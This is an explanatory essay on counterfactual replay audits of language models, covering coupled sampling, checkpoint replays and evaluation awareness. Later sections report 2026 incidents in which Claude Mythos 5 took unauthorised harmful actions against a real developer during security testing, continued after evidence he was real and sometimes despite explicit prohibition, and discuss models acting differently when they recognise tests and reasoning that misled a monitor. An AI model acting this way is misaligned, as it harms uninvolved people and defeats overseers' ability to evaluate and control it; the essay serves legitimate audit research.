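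To test whether tone affects the voucher, the auditor makes the customer's message in turn 2 angry. Turns 3 to 6 no longer fit it, because the assistant still thanks the customer for being patient and the customer still replies that there is no hurry.

The auditor can *replay* the conversation, which means restarting it from a chosen point after an edit, in three main ways:

- *Fixed continuation*: keep turns 3 to 6 as recorded and let the model write only turn 7.
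- *Regenerated continuation*: discard turns 3 to 6 and let the conversation run again from the edited message.
- *Coupled continuation*: regenerate the turns, but reuse the random draws behind the original ones.

These options have different estimands. Let *t* be the original tone and *t′* the edited one. Let *M*(*t*, *u*) be the turns that follow tone *t* when the random draws are *u*, and let *f*(*t*, *m*) be the probability of a voucher after tone *t* and later turns *m*.

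- fixed: the average of *f*(*t′*, *m*) − *f*(*t*, *m*) over the recorded continuations *m*
- regenerated: the average of *f*(*t′*, *M*(*t′*, *u′*)) minus the average of *f*(*t*, *M*(*t*, *u*)), with separate draws *u* and *u′*
- coupled: *f*(*t′*, *M*(*t′*, *u*)) − *f*(*t*, *M*(*t*, *u*)) for one conversation, with the same draws *u*

The fixed continuation measures a *direct effect*, which leaves out whatever the tone does through the later turns. The regenerated continuation measures the *total effect*. The two can have opposite signs. Suppose that all that matters in turns 3 to 6 is whether the assistant apologises, with these invented rates:

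| Tone of turn 2 | Assistant apologises | Voucher after an apology | Voucher without one | Vouchers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 30% | 70% | 40% | 49% |
| Angry | 80% | 60% | 30% | 54% |

When the auditor keeps the later turns fixed, anger lowers the chance of a voucher by 10 percentage points. When the auditor regenerates the later turns, anger raises the chance by 5 points, because an angry message more often leads to an apology.

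Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, measured both effects in generated text. They had Llama 3 8B write census records for fictional people and used the 114 valid ones. Each record gave the person's sex early on, then details such as marital status and occupation, then income. The researchers changed the sex and either kept the original details up to income or regenerated everything after the change. Either way, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when their sex was changed, and most women's stayed the same or rose. The income changes varied more when the other details were also regenerated. Men and women had the same median income in the original records, so comparing medians would not have revealed these effects.

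### Reusing the random draws

The *sampler* is the software that draws each token from the model's probabilities. Chatzi and colleagues use a *Gumbel-max* sampler, which adds a random number to the natural logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. To make each random number, the sampler draws *r* uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes −ln(−ln *r*). This method picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigned it.

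Suppose the assistant starts turn 7 with "Yes" or "No", and the random numbers are 0.20 for "Yes" and 0.50 for "No". The auditor tries two edits, one that lowers the probability of "Yes" and one that raises it.

| Probability of "Yes" | Total for "Yes" | Total for "No" | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (original) | −0.51 + 0.20 = −0.31 | −0.92 + 0.50 = −0.42 | Yes |
| 0.5 (first edit) | −0.69 + 0.20 = −0.49 | −0.69 + 0.50 = −0.19 | No |
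| 0.7 (second edit) | −0.36 + 0.20 = −0.16 | −1.20 + 0.50 = −0.70 | Yes |

The second edit could not have changed the answer, whatever the random numbers were. A Gumbel-max sampler switches to another token only if the edit raises that token's probability relative to the original token's, a property called *counterfactual stability*.

Sharing the draws removes much of the noise from an audit. In the earlier example, where the approval probabilities were 0.5 and 0.6, separate runs of the two versions disagreed 50% of the time. With shared draws and a one-token decision, they disagree 10% of the time, and every disagreement is due to the edit. The variance of the difference falls from 0.49 to 0.09, so the auditor needs less than a fifth as many pairs for the same precision.

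Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at every position, because a run that starts partway through a reply with only the same seed would use the first draws on the wrong words. If nobody saved the state, an algorithm in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) can draw random numbers that would have produced the recorded text. This requires access to the model's probabilities. If an auditor knows only that the model wrote "Yes" at a probability of 0.6, an edit that lowers the probability to 0.5 leaves "Yes" in place for 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 83% of such draws.

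### Why the answer depends on the sampler

Another sampler can use the same probabilities and still give a different counterfactual. *Inverse transform sampling* divides the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability. It then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose segment contains it. Suppose the assistant can offer a voucher, a discount or nothing, and the number is 0.78.

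| | Voucher | Discount | Nothing | Result at 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 to 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.80 to 1 | Discount |
| Edited | 0 to 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 | Nothing |

The edit multiplied the probability of a discount by 1.5, a larger factor than for any other offer, yet the customer loses the discount. A Gumbel-max sampler would have kept it. Each offer is as likely under one sampler as under the other, both before and after the edit, so no one could tell from a record of ordinary outputs which counterfactual is right.

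As with edited photographs, this identifiability problem affects flip rates and claims about one customer, but not the average effect. Ravfogel and colleagues defend the Gumbel-max method mainly by pointing to its long use in models of how people choose. An auditor who controls the sampler can say what that software would have done with the same random draws, which is a narrower claim than saying what "the model" would have done.

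*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) shows that when judges compare three or more models in pairs, using shared rather than separate draws can also change the models' ranking, even with unlimited samples. A win rate, like a flip rate, depends on which outputs the auditor pairs.

Coupling also weakens as a text gets longer. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama write a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a magical island and loses everything. When they renamed the captain Maeve and reused the draws, the story stayed the same for a few sentences, but then Maeve wished for a lost love and got a happy ending. Deleting "trusty" from the first sentence changed only the last few words. Across 4,000 edited replies to users' questions, coupled continuations were closer to the originals than freshly sampled ones, and Gumbel-max kept them closer than inverse transform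 sampling did. But once the two texts differ, each later token has a different history, and one extra word means that every word after it uses a draw the original used for a different word.

Ravfogel and colleagues used coupling to look for side effects of changes inside a model. They altered GPT2-XL so that it would place the Louvre in Rome, then regenerated 500 continuations of Wikipedia sentences on other subjects using the same random draws. The new continuations differed from the originals by 10% to 15%, whereas a perfectly targeted change would have left them unchanged. The other interventions they tested, including steering, changed the continuations more. An auditor could check a steering vector in the same way.

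### When the same token means a different action

Sharing random draws token by token makes the recorded token more likely to appear again, even if it no longer means the same thing. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, illustrate this with a text game. An agent meets a bear in the woods and picks option 2, to hide. The researchers ask what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion. Token-level coupling favours option 2 again, which makes a cautious agent act recklessly.

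Their method adds a variable for the meaning of an action, such as cautious or courageous, and works in three steps:

1. Infer the random factors behind the recorded meaning, here "cautious".
2. Use those factors to work out the meaning in the new situation. It can change if the new situation makes caution much less likely.
3. Choose among the actions with that meaning, in proportion to the model's own probabilities for them.

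Suppose that in the jungle the model gives the three options probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the second step again yields caution. The method rules out option 2 and rescales the others to 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 and 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. The categories can come from human labels, a trained classifier or another language model. The method needs many samples of the model's output but no access to its internals.

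Pona and colleagues tested their method on 250 short biographies by GPT2-XL, which they steered from writing about men to writing about women. The most likely profession changed in 4% of cases with it and 40% with token-level coupling. When they changed the last token of a prompt for Reddit comments, the most likely emotion changed in 2% of cases with their method and 32% with token-level coupling for GPT2-XL, and in 5% and 37% for a small Llama model. The gap was smaller with categories that a language model had found by itself, at 27% against 54% and 41% against 67%.

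These figures show that the method preserves the chosen meaning, as intended. They don't show that its counterfactuals are more accurate, because nobody knows what the true ones are. Keeping the profession stable may even defeat the purpose of an audit that measures how often a change of gender changes the profession, since the result is 4% or 40% depending on the method. Pona and colleagues prove that their counterfactuals, averaged over the random factors, match an ordinary regenerated run, so the choice of categories, like the choice of sampler, affects claims about individual runs but not the average.

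### The environment has to respond too

The customer wrote turns 4 and 6 of the kettle conversation, so to regenerate them the auditor usually has to use a second language model to play the customer. The total effect then depends on that model as well. If it writes angry customers who threaten legal action, the audit's result will include the effect of the threats. Agents that use tools raise the same problem, because a website, a database or a machine responds differently to a different action.

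In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) model an agent's run as a chain of four parts: the user's prompt *X*, the agent's action *A*, the environment's feedback *Z* and the agent's report *Y*. In their test case, an operator asks Llama 3 8B to configure a mobile phone network, and the network returns data rates and delays. The operator then wants to know what would have happened with a different request, such as one for a different number of users.

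The random draws behind *A* and *Y* are available because the agent's sampler made them, but the conditions behind *Z*, such as signal strength and traffic timing, must be inferred. Farzaneh and colleagues train a neural network on simulated runs to infer those conditions from the recorded action and feedback. They then regenerate the action with the saved draws, run the simulator under the inferred conditions and regenerate the report.

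They compared this method with a fresh run, in which the new request is submitted to the network again. The method's estimated data rates had about half the error of the fresh run's, and its estimated delays had about a third less error. GPT-4 compared the reports from 100 cases with the true counterfactual reports and judged the method's report the closest in 92 cases and the fresh run's in 8. A fresh run can reliably estimate an average effect, but it happens under new conditions, so it is a poor guide to what would have happened on the original occasion.

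The researchers knew the true counterfactuals only because their "real" network was a detailed simulation that they could rerun with the same random seed. The simulator in their method was a simplified version of the same software. A simulated customer is unlikely to resemble a real customer as closely as that simulator resembled the "real" network.

### Restoring the environment from a checkpoint

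If the environment is software that the auditor controls, the auditor can save its complete state and return to it. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, do this to train agents that answer questions by searching and reading documents. To find out how much a single decision, such as a search, contributed to the final answer, they run the agent's chosen action and an alternative separately from the same saved state. The same unchanged agent then finishes both branches. An auditor could use the original and edited messages in place of the two actions.

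Their design depends on several conditions:

- The saved state has to contain everything that affects what happens next, including the state of the tools, the version of the search index, counters and the random number generators. The agent still sees only its own history.
- The agent that finishes the branches must not change between them. The result is relative to that agent.
- The choice of alternative can depend only on what came before the saved point, not on the action it replaces or on how the run ended.
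- The branches can share future random draws, but these must be independent of the draw behind the original action. Sharing them changes the variance of the difference but not its average.

Regenerating both branches keeps an auditor from mistaking chance for an effect of the edit. Suppose each conversation has a 50% chance of ending in a voucher, regardless of tone. An auditor picks conversations that ended without one, rewrites the polite message in each as an angry one, and replays them. About half now end in a voucher, so anger seems to help when these replays are compared with the recorded endings. Replaying the original polite messages would also produce vouchers in about half, so comparing the two sets of replays would show no effect.

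Meng and colleagues also prove that if imperfect restoration shifts no outcome's probability in a replayed branch by more than *δ*, the difference between the branches is off by at most 2*δ*. With *δ* = 0.02, the error could reach 4 percentage points, enough to create or hide a 3-point effect. In 39,936 test restorations, the researchers found no mismatch in the fields they checked or in the environment's next response. However, their documents and search tool ran locally. Live websites change between runs, and an agent can't unsend an email, so the auditor has to run such actions in an isolated copy or an emulator.

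### A replay audit with noise controls

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, used checkpoints to test whether AI agents treat a speaker differently because of how it phrases things. The agents, all running on a DeepSeek model, played Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify and vote out hidden werewolves. Each speech starts as a structured record, such as a recommendation that player 2 vote to execute player 1, which the model then puts into words. The other players see only the words, so the researchers could rewrite those and keep the content. The audit had four steps:

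1. Play 30 games with seven players each and save a checkpoint at the start of every day.
2. Replay each day with one player's wording rewritten throughout. One experiment used simpler language, richer language or a neutral paraphrase. Another used four patterns of blunt and friendly phrasing.
3. Reuse the saved model responses up to that player's first rewritten speech, and generate everything afterwards anew.
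4. Replay the same day twice with no rewriting.

Each living player took a turn as the speaker whose words were rewritten, which gave 289 combinations of player and day and 4,335 replays, at a cost of about $195. Before a rewrite entered the game, a program checked that it kept the same players, roles and actions, and another language model checked that it kept the reasons. If two attempts failed, the speaker used the original wording. This happened in about 1% of cases in the first experiment but in 11% for one of the blunt patterns, which would have shrunk any effect.

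The estimand is the total effect of a speaker's wording on the rest of that day. The researchers compared the other players' votes with those in the original game:

| Wording of one player's speeches | Other players' votes that changed |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 14.2% |
| Neutral paraphrase | 12.1% |
| Simpler language | 16.3% |
| Richer language | 16.0% |

Without the unedited replays, an auditor might conclude that simpler language had changed 16% of the votes, when nearly all of those changes were noise. Simpler and richer language each changed about 4 percentage points more votes than the neutral paraphrase, which is a sham edit. They changed only about 2 points more than no edit, and the confidence intervals for that comparison included zero. Neither these differences nor any effect of politeness remained statistically significant after correction for 15 tests.

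Li and colleagues also conclude that wording had no practically relevant effect on trust, which the players rated from 1 to 10. On average, these ratings changed by almost the same amount with and without rewriting, but that is weak evidence because the measure ignores direction. Suppose unedited replays raise half the ratings by one point and lower the other half by one. If rewriting also lowered every rating by half a point, the changes would be +0.5 and −1.5, and their average size would still be 1. When the researchers did look at direction, friendly phrasing lowered other villagers' trust in the speaker by 0.08 points, and speakers with simpler language received 0.09 more votes a day, compared with a baseline of about one. Both analyses were exploratory, so the results justify another test but don't establish bias.

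### Histories the model would not have written

A fixed continuation takes the least work and keeps the two inputs almost identical, but it can be off-distribution in a way that a single edited document is not. After the angry message, the record contains replies under the assistant's name that the assistant might never have written. Its decision in turn 7 could be a reaction to what looks like its own odd behavior. The same can happen even before any edit if the record comes from an older model or a human employee.

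An auditor with access to the model's probabilities can measure the misfit. If the recorded turn 3 is a thousand times less likely after the angry message than after the polite one, the edited history is one that the model would hardly ever produce. The same ratios can partly replace regeneration. In the voucher example, apologies are 0.8 ÷ 0.3 = 2.67 times as likely after anger, and their absence is 0.2 ÷ 0.7 = 0.29 times as likely. Giving the polite records these weights, but using the voucher rates that follow an angry message, yields

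0.3 × 2.67 × 60% + 0.7 × 0.29 × 30% ≈ 54%

which is the overall rate for angry customers. This works only if the recorded continuations include the kinds that anger produces. With long replies, a few records can receive nearly all the weight. The auditor also needs probabilities for the customer's turns.

Regenerating produces natural histories but makes the two conversations harder to compare. One customer may mention a warranty and the other may not, or the angry customer may leave before turn 7, leaving no voucher decision to compare. Dropping those conversations would leave only the angry customers who stayed, perhaps because the assistant had treated them well. The auditor can avoid dropping conversations by choosing an outcome that all of them have, such as total compensation paid, and counting zero for customers who receive nothing.

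A compromise is to keep the customer's recorded messages and regenerate only the assistant's. This requires no simulated customer and lets the assistant respond to the anger. But the customer will send a photo even if the assistant no longer asks for one, and the polite messages in turns 4 and 6 may calm the exchange. The measured effect therefore includes the tone's influence through the assistant's replies but not through the customer's later behavior.

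Running both a fixed and a regenerated version can show where an effect comes from. In the voucher example, the direct effect of anger is −10 points and the total effect is +5. The 15-point difference comes through the apology, because anger makes an apology 50 points more common and an apology raises the chance of a voucher by 30 points. A shop that wanted to treat polite and angry customers alike would have to correct both parts, because removing only the penalty for anger would widen the gap from 5 points to 15.

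## What if the model recognises the edited run as a test?

Restoring a run from a checkpoint can reproduce the state of every tool, but no real customer is waiting for the outcome. If the model notices this, it may behave differently than in ordinary use, as Slack and colleagues designed their classifiers to do. If it does so in both branches, comparing them won't reveal the problem.

"Test or real" can also be the attribute under audit. For example, a model may have done something harmful, and the auditor wants to know whether it would have done the same if it had known that the people affected were real. The attribute has two parts. *Simulation awareness* is a model's recognition that the people, websites or tool results it encounters aren't real. *Evaluation awareness* is its recognition that someone is testing it. The underlying facts can occur in any combination:

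| | The model's actions reach real people | The model's actions reach nobody real |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is testing the model | A test with access to the live internet | An ordinary simulated test |
| Nobody is testing the model | Ordinary use | A company runs a training exercise for its staff |

If the model recognises the edited run as a test, the audit may overstate or understate its misconduct. The model may do things it would otherwise avoid because it thinks nobody can get hurt, or it may behave unusually well because it thinks someone is checking its conduct.

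### The Mythos 5 investigation

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, tested the cybersecurity skills of several models. During the testing, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions against a real software developer who was not involved. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). UK AISI found unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those were among Mythos 5's 43 runs.

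During the run, Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. An obvious explanation is that it acted as it did because it believed they were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this explanation by changing the evidence in front of the model:

1. They summarised the run up to the point just before a harmful step. Long agent runs normally rely on such summaries, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once.
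2. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones.
3. They made between 0 and 16 further edits indicating that the developer was a real person unconnected with the test. They chose the edits at random, but used only combinations that were compatible with one another.
4. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another language model invented the tool responses, and nothing reached the internet.
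5. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

Each model ran 25 times at each of nine levels, from no edits to 16. The separate questions check whether an edit has changed how the model classifies the attribute, just as asking people which race a name suggests checks a name swap.

After about four edits, most of Mythos 5's answers described continuing as harmful and out of scope. Its conduct didn't change, and with all 16 edits it continued in 25 of 25 runs. When the researchers then added a section that explicitly prohibited any attack on the developer, Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

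If the model's belief that the developer was simulated had caused its conduct, weakening that belief should have reduced the conduct. The result is especially strong because none of the edits visibly changed what the model did, even though some stated that the developer was outside the authorised scope and others that the approach was unlikely to help with the task.

The prohibition had by far the largest effect, reducing the share of runs that continued from 100% to 12%. With so few runs, the true rate under the prohibition could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The added section also repeated that the developer was real and told the model to undo its earlier actions, so we can't tell which part mattered. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such instructions would often come from the system prompt or the user, not a summary, but they still find it concerning that the model sometimes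 ignored the instructions.

### What the model believed while it was acting

A model's answer to a direct question may not match what it assumes while it works, because the question raises a possibility the model might otherwise never consider. Across the models that continued, the share of continuing runs that contained any explicit reasoning about harm ranged from 11% to 57%.

The edits also became less effective as each run went on. In the runs with all 16 edits, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the developer again after every turn, and it said more often in later turns that the developer was simulated. New evidence doesn't seem to explain the shift. Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, reviewed the tool results and judged that they were evidence against a connection between the developer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, were neutral in 6 and supported a connection in 1. An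 auditor who checks an attribute only when making the edit can therefore wrongly assume that it stays fixed for the rest of the run.

The wording of the question also mattered. Järviniemi and colleagues asked seven models whether continuing would harm a real person. Six often said it would, but continued anyway when they resumed the task. When the researchers asked whether the developer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

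The edited summary still listed steps that Mythos 5 had already taken against the developer. Mythos 5 might never have taken those steps if it had known from the start that the developer was real. The experiment therefore measures the effect of giving the model better information partway through the run. An auditor would have to replay the run from the beginning to measure the effect of having that information all along.

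### Anthropic's replays of other incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents in which its models gained access to real outside systems during security tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but they did because of a configuration error. Anthropic had at first attributed the models' conduct to a belief that their targets were simulated. It later withdrew that explanation, saying it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said they believed.

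One of these incidents also involved Mythos 5, and the replays gave a similar result to UK AISI's. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, whereas none of the 16 edits in UK AISI's experiment stopped it. The two replays used different incidents and edits, so it's hard to say what evidence would be unambiguous enough to stop a model.

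Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the incident one at a time, without the rest of the run. These copies were much more likely to read the results as signs of a real system. The evidence was the same but the surrounding task had changed, which suggests that the model's pursuit of the task biased its reading of the evidence.

The model's answers depended on who it thought would see them. It was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answer. Evaluation awareness can therefore also distort its answers to the questions used to check an edit.

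Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted an attack on it. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it significantly less likely to proceed. An edit stating that the company was real would have added no new information. An auditor therefore needs to vary whether the target is real separately from whether the attack is authorised, because a model's decision may depend on only one of them.

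In a third incident, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real, but in most replays it carried on. The original run is therefore weak evidence that the model's belief controlled its conduct, and an auditor who relies on a single run can misjudge a model's restraint as easily as its bias.

### When the model sees through the replay

Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their analysis of the edited summaries because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. They did include it in a wider evaluation of eight models on 100 invented security exercises. GPT-6 Astra correctly noted in its reasoning in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It attempted the most serious harmful step against an uninvolved party in 32% of runs.

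That 32% says very little about what GPT-6 Astra would do if it took the situation to be real. Let *a* be its rate of harmful attempts in the runs where it called the results fabricated, and *b* its rate in the others. Then

0.32 = 0.89 × *a* + 0.11 × *b*

The overall figure is consistent with any value of *b*, with *a* falling from 36% when *b* is 0 to 24% when *b* is 100%. The researchers could measure *b* from the transcripts, but only about 33 of the 300 runs would qualify, and those might differ from the rest in other ways. For example, some might have ended before the model could notice anything odd.

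An edit can't solve this problem. An auditor can write that a developer is real, but the replay must stay simulated so that nobody gets hurt. The better a model is at checking its surroundings, the more likely it is to find that the statement is false.

Recent Claude models raise the opposite concern, that they behave well because they recognise they are being tested. Mythos 5 attempted the most serious step in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But the newer models also suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend), a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports Anthropic's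 suggestion that improved training may have contributed.

A simple calculation shows how much awareness the sceptical explanation needs. Suppose that Opus 5 never misbehaves when it recognises the test and otherwise behaves exactly like Mythos 5. To bring the rate down from 60% to 1%, it would have to recognise the test in a share *q* of runs such that

0.60 × (1 − *q*) = 0.01

which gives *q* ≈ 98%. If it recognised the test less often than that, some of the improvement would have to come from elsewhere. Unfortunately, nobody can measure *q* directly. Mythos 5 mentioned an alignment test in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it gave that answer 45% of the time. The question may have revealed a suspicion that the model had kept to itself, or it may have created one.

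Recognition also makes a clean record weaker evidence. Opus 5.5 made no serious attempt in 300 runs. If those runs were independent, an auditor could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1%. If the model recognised the test in 80% of them, only 60 runs would show how it behaves when unobserved, and the limit would rise to about 5%. The real limit is higher because the runs were not fully independent: they were three repetitions of the same 100 exercises.

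When Anthropic added more alignment exercises to a model's training, biased reasoning became less common on a held-out test. This is some evidence for the effect of training, and it doesn't depend on comparing finished models. It supports the more favourable explanation, although the model could also have learned to recognise tests of that kind.

### Paired test and deployment prompts

An auditor can try to measure any effect of evaluation awareness on behavior with paired inputs that differ only in whether they look like a test. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) proposes a protocol that places the same request after one of three introductions, which describe it as "part of an internal safety evaluation", "sent by a user in a live interaction" or "a standalone request". The rest of the introduction and its position in the prompt stay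 the same.

They also write two versions of each request, because an ordinary change of wording can alter a model's answer too. The effect of the introduction should be larger than the effect of rewording. Their instructions for checking the two versions list differences that can slip in by accident:

- *Scope*: one version asks for a single example and the other for a list.
- *Form*: one asks for prose and the other for code or a poem.
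- *Audience*: one is for a child and the other for a graduate student.
- *Purpose*: one asks how to do something and the other why it is dangerous.
- *Identity*: one names a particular product, such as Windows, and the other doesn't.

A separate check should confirm that the introductions don't change who gives the instruction, what limits apply to the task or what form the answer should take. For example, "The safety team requires you to answer this test question in one word" would change all three along with the test status. Burnat and Davidson plan to have three people compare the two wordings of each request, but a language model did this in their pilot.

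The pilot used 20 requests, most of them harmful or borderline, and collected 840 answers from each model. These are the results for OLMo-3-Instruct, a small open model:

| Introduction | Refused | Gave harmful help |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 59.3% | 3.6% |
| Live interaction | 55.0% | 7.1% |
| Standalone request | 47.5% | 6.4% |

The neutral introduction is needed to interpret these figures. Calling the request a safety evaluation raised refusals by 11.8 percentage points, but calling it a live interaction also raised them by 7.5 points, so much of the first effect may come from describing any context at all. The difference in refusals between the evaluation and live introductions was small enough to be due to chance. The difference in harmful help was statistically significant, but a single request produced 29 of the 48 harmful answers.

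Other models reacted the opposite way. Llama-3.1-8B refused 19.6 points less often under the evaluation introduction than under the live one. However, the contrast between models mostly disappeared when a second language model judged the answers. The first judge assessed whether the answer helped with a harmful request, while the second looked for unsafe content and sometimes flagged refusals because they named the dangerous topic.

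The evaluation introduction also contains the word "safety", which, as Burnat and Davidson acknowledge, may make a model cautious whether or not it thinks it is being tested. An auditor could separate the two effects by also trying the introductions "part of an internal spelling evaluation" and "sent by a user in a live interaction that we monitor for safety". If the first had no effect and the second increased refusals, the model would be reacting to the word "safety" and not to the test.

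Even a well-matched introduction changes only the prompt's description of the situation. A model told that it is deployed can still infer a test from the rest of the input, as the model trained to mark tests did.

### Which cues give a test away?

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small open models to classify prompts as tests or real use and to explain their answers. For models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the stated reasons concerned the prompt's format, such as multiple-choice options, or artificial details, such as an invented website. For models with around 12 billion, about 60% did, and around 35% involved remembering a known benchmark or working out what the prompt was meant to test.

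A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so the researchers also estimated how much each token contributed to the classification in two models. In the smaller model, 5% of the tokens accounted for about 70% of the total contribution, compared with about 45% in the larger one. This is consistent with the larger model relying less on a few telltale marks and more on the meaning of the whole prompt. But the estimate compares the prompt with an input of zeros, which models don't receive in normal use, so it has the same weakness as replacing a word with a placeholder.

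If the trend holds, rewriting a multiple-choice question as an ordinary message may be enough to disguise a test from a very small model, but a larger one may still recognise the situation the message describes. Singh and Chaudhary tested no models larger than 14 billion parameters, so we can't tell from their results how leading models recognise tests.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found a way to separate the situation from its presentation. They started from records of their own institute's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and made three sets of runs:

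| Set | Task | Users and tools |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded use | real | real |
| Recorded tasks, run again | real | simulated |
| Chances to sabotage safety research | invented | simulated |

The first two sets contain the same tasks, so a model that can tell them apart must be using something about the simulation. Any difference between the last two must come from the task, because both use the same simulation.

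The researchers gave models one recorded run and one simulated run and asked which was the test. When the tasks were real, most models did worse than guessing, and the best was right 62% of the time. When the simulated run offered a chance to sabotage research, every model identified it as the test more readily. Models could still recognise a test by its task, even though simulated users and tools had become hard to tell from real ones.

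Improving the simulation can't remove suspicion that comes from the task itself. Souly and colleagues argue that such suspicion doesn't always invalidate a test. If a company really asked a model to help retrain itself, the model might suspect a test then too, so its behavior in the simulation would still be a fair guide to its real behavior. This argument holds only if tasks that raise suspicion are as common in the test as in real use, or if the auditor reports their results separately.

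The comparison is imperfect. All the recorded runs came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the simulated ones came from whichever model was judging, so the two sets could differ in style. The real tasks also came from one organisation whose business is testing AI models, so they may look more like tests than most people's tasks do. In the simulated runs, the language model playing the user could go back and try again if the tested model refused or mentioned a test. Counting only the final attempt would miss any suspicion voiced in earlier ones, so the researchers also reported results for all attempts.

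One model may recognise a simulation that another does not. The wider evaluation in the Mythos 5 investigation also used language models to simulate tools, and most models in it stated in less than 10% of runs that their tool results were fabricated, far less often than GPT-6 Astra did. An auditor therefore has to measure recognition again for each new model, using the same kind of task as in the audit.

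### Does misconduct in a recognised simulation count?

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful conduct as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the environment as simulated. Their best argument is the incident, in which Mythos 5 called a real person simulated and acted on that conclusion. They also compiled 15 kinds of invalid reason that models gave when asked whether the developer was real, all favouring the answer "simulated". In 12% of its answers, for example, Mythos 5 treated the 2026 date as a sign of a simulation, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.

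If auditors discounted misconduct whenever a model says that nothing is real, they would also excuse misconduct when the model is wrong. Anthropic found that an automated monitor reading Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed one of the earlier incidents, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

The case for discounting the behaviour is stronger for GPT-6 Astra, which was right that its tool results were fabricated. Someone who crashes a plane in a flight simulator isn't necessarily a dangerous pilot. If a model could always tell a simulation from the real thing, its conduct in simulations would be weak evidence of how it would act in reality. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that Astra's actions were still outside the scope it had been given. That shows a failure to follow instructions, but not that the model would knowingly harm a real person.

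How much to discount depends on how often the model mistakes a real situation for a simulated one. If it makes this mistake in a share *e* of real tasks and then misbehaves in a share *a* of those, the mistake leads to misconduct in *e* × *a* of all real tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that models showed simulation awareness in 0.76% of the company's internal use. Purely for illustration, combining that with GPT-6 Astra's 32% gives

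0.0076 × 0.32 ≈ 0.24%

or about 24 tasks in every 10,000. The two figures come from very different tasks, and the exercises behind the 32% were designed to tempt the model, so this is not a forecast. It does show why neither extreme is right: 32% would greatly overstate the risk, but treating the result as worthless would assume that *e* is zero.

To estimate *e*, an auditor would have to count how often the model confuses records from real systems with records from simulated ones during a task that gives it a reason to do so. Testing the model on the records alone could give the wrong estimate, because Mythos 5 classified the same tool results as real when it saw them alone and as simulated when it was trying to finish a task.
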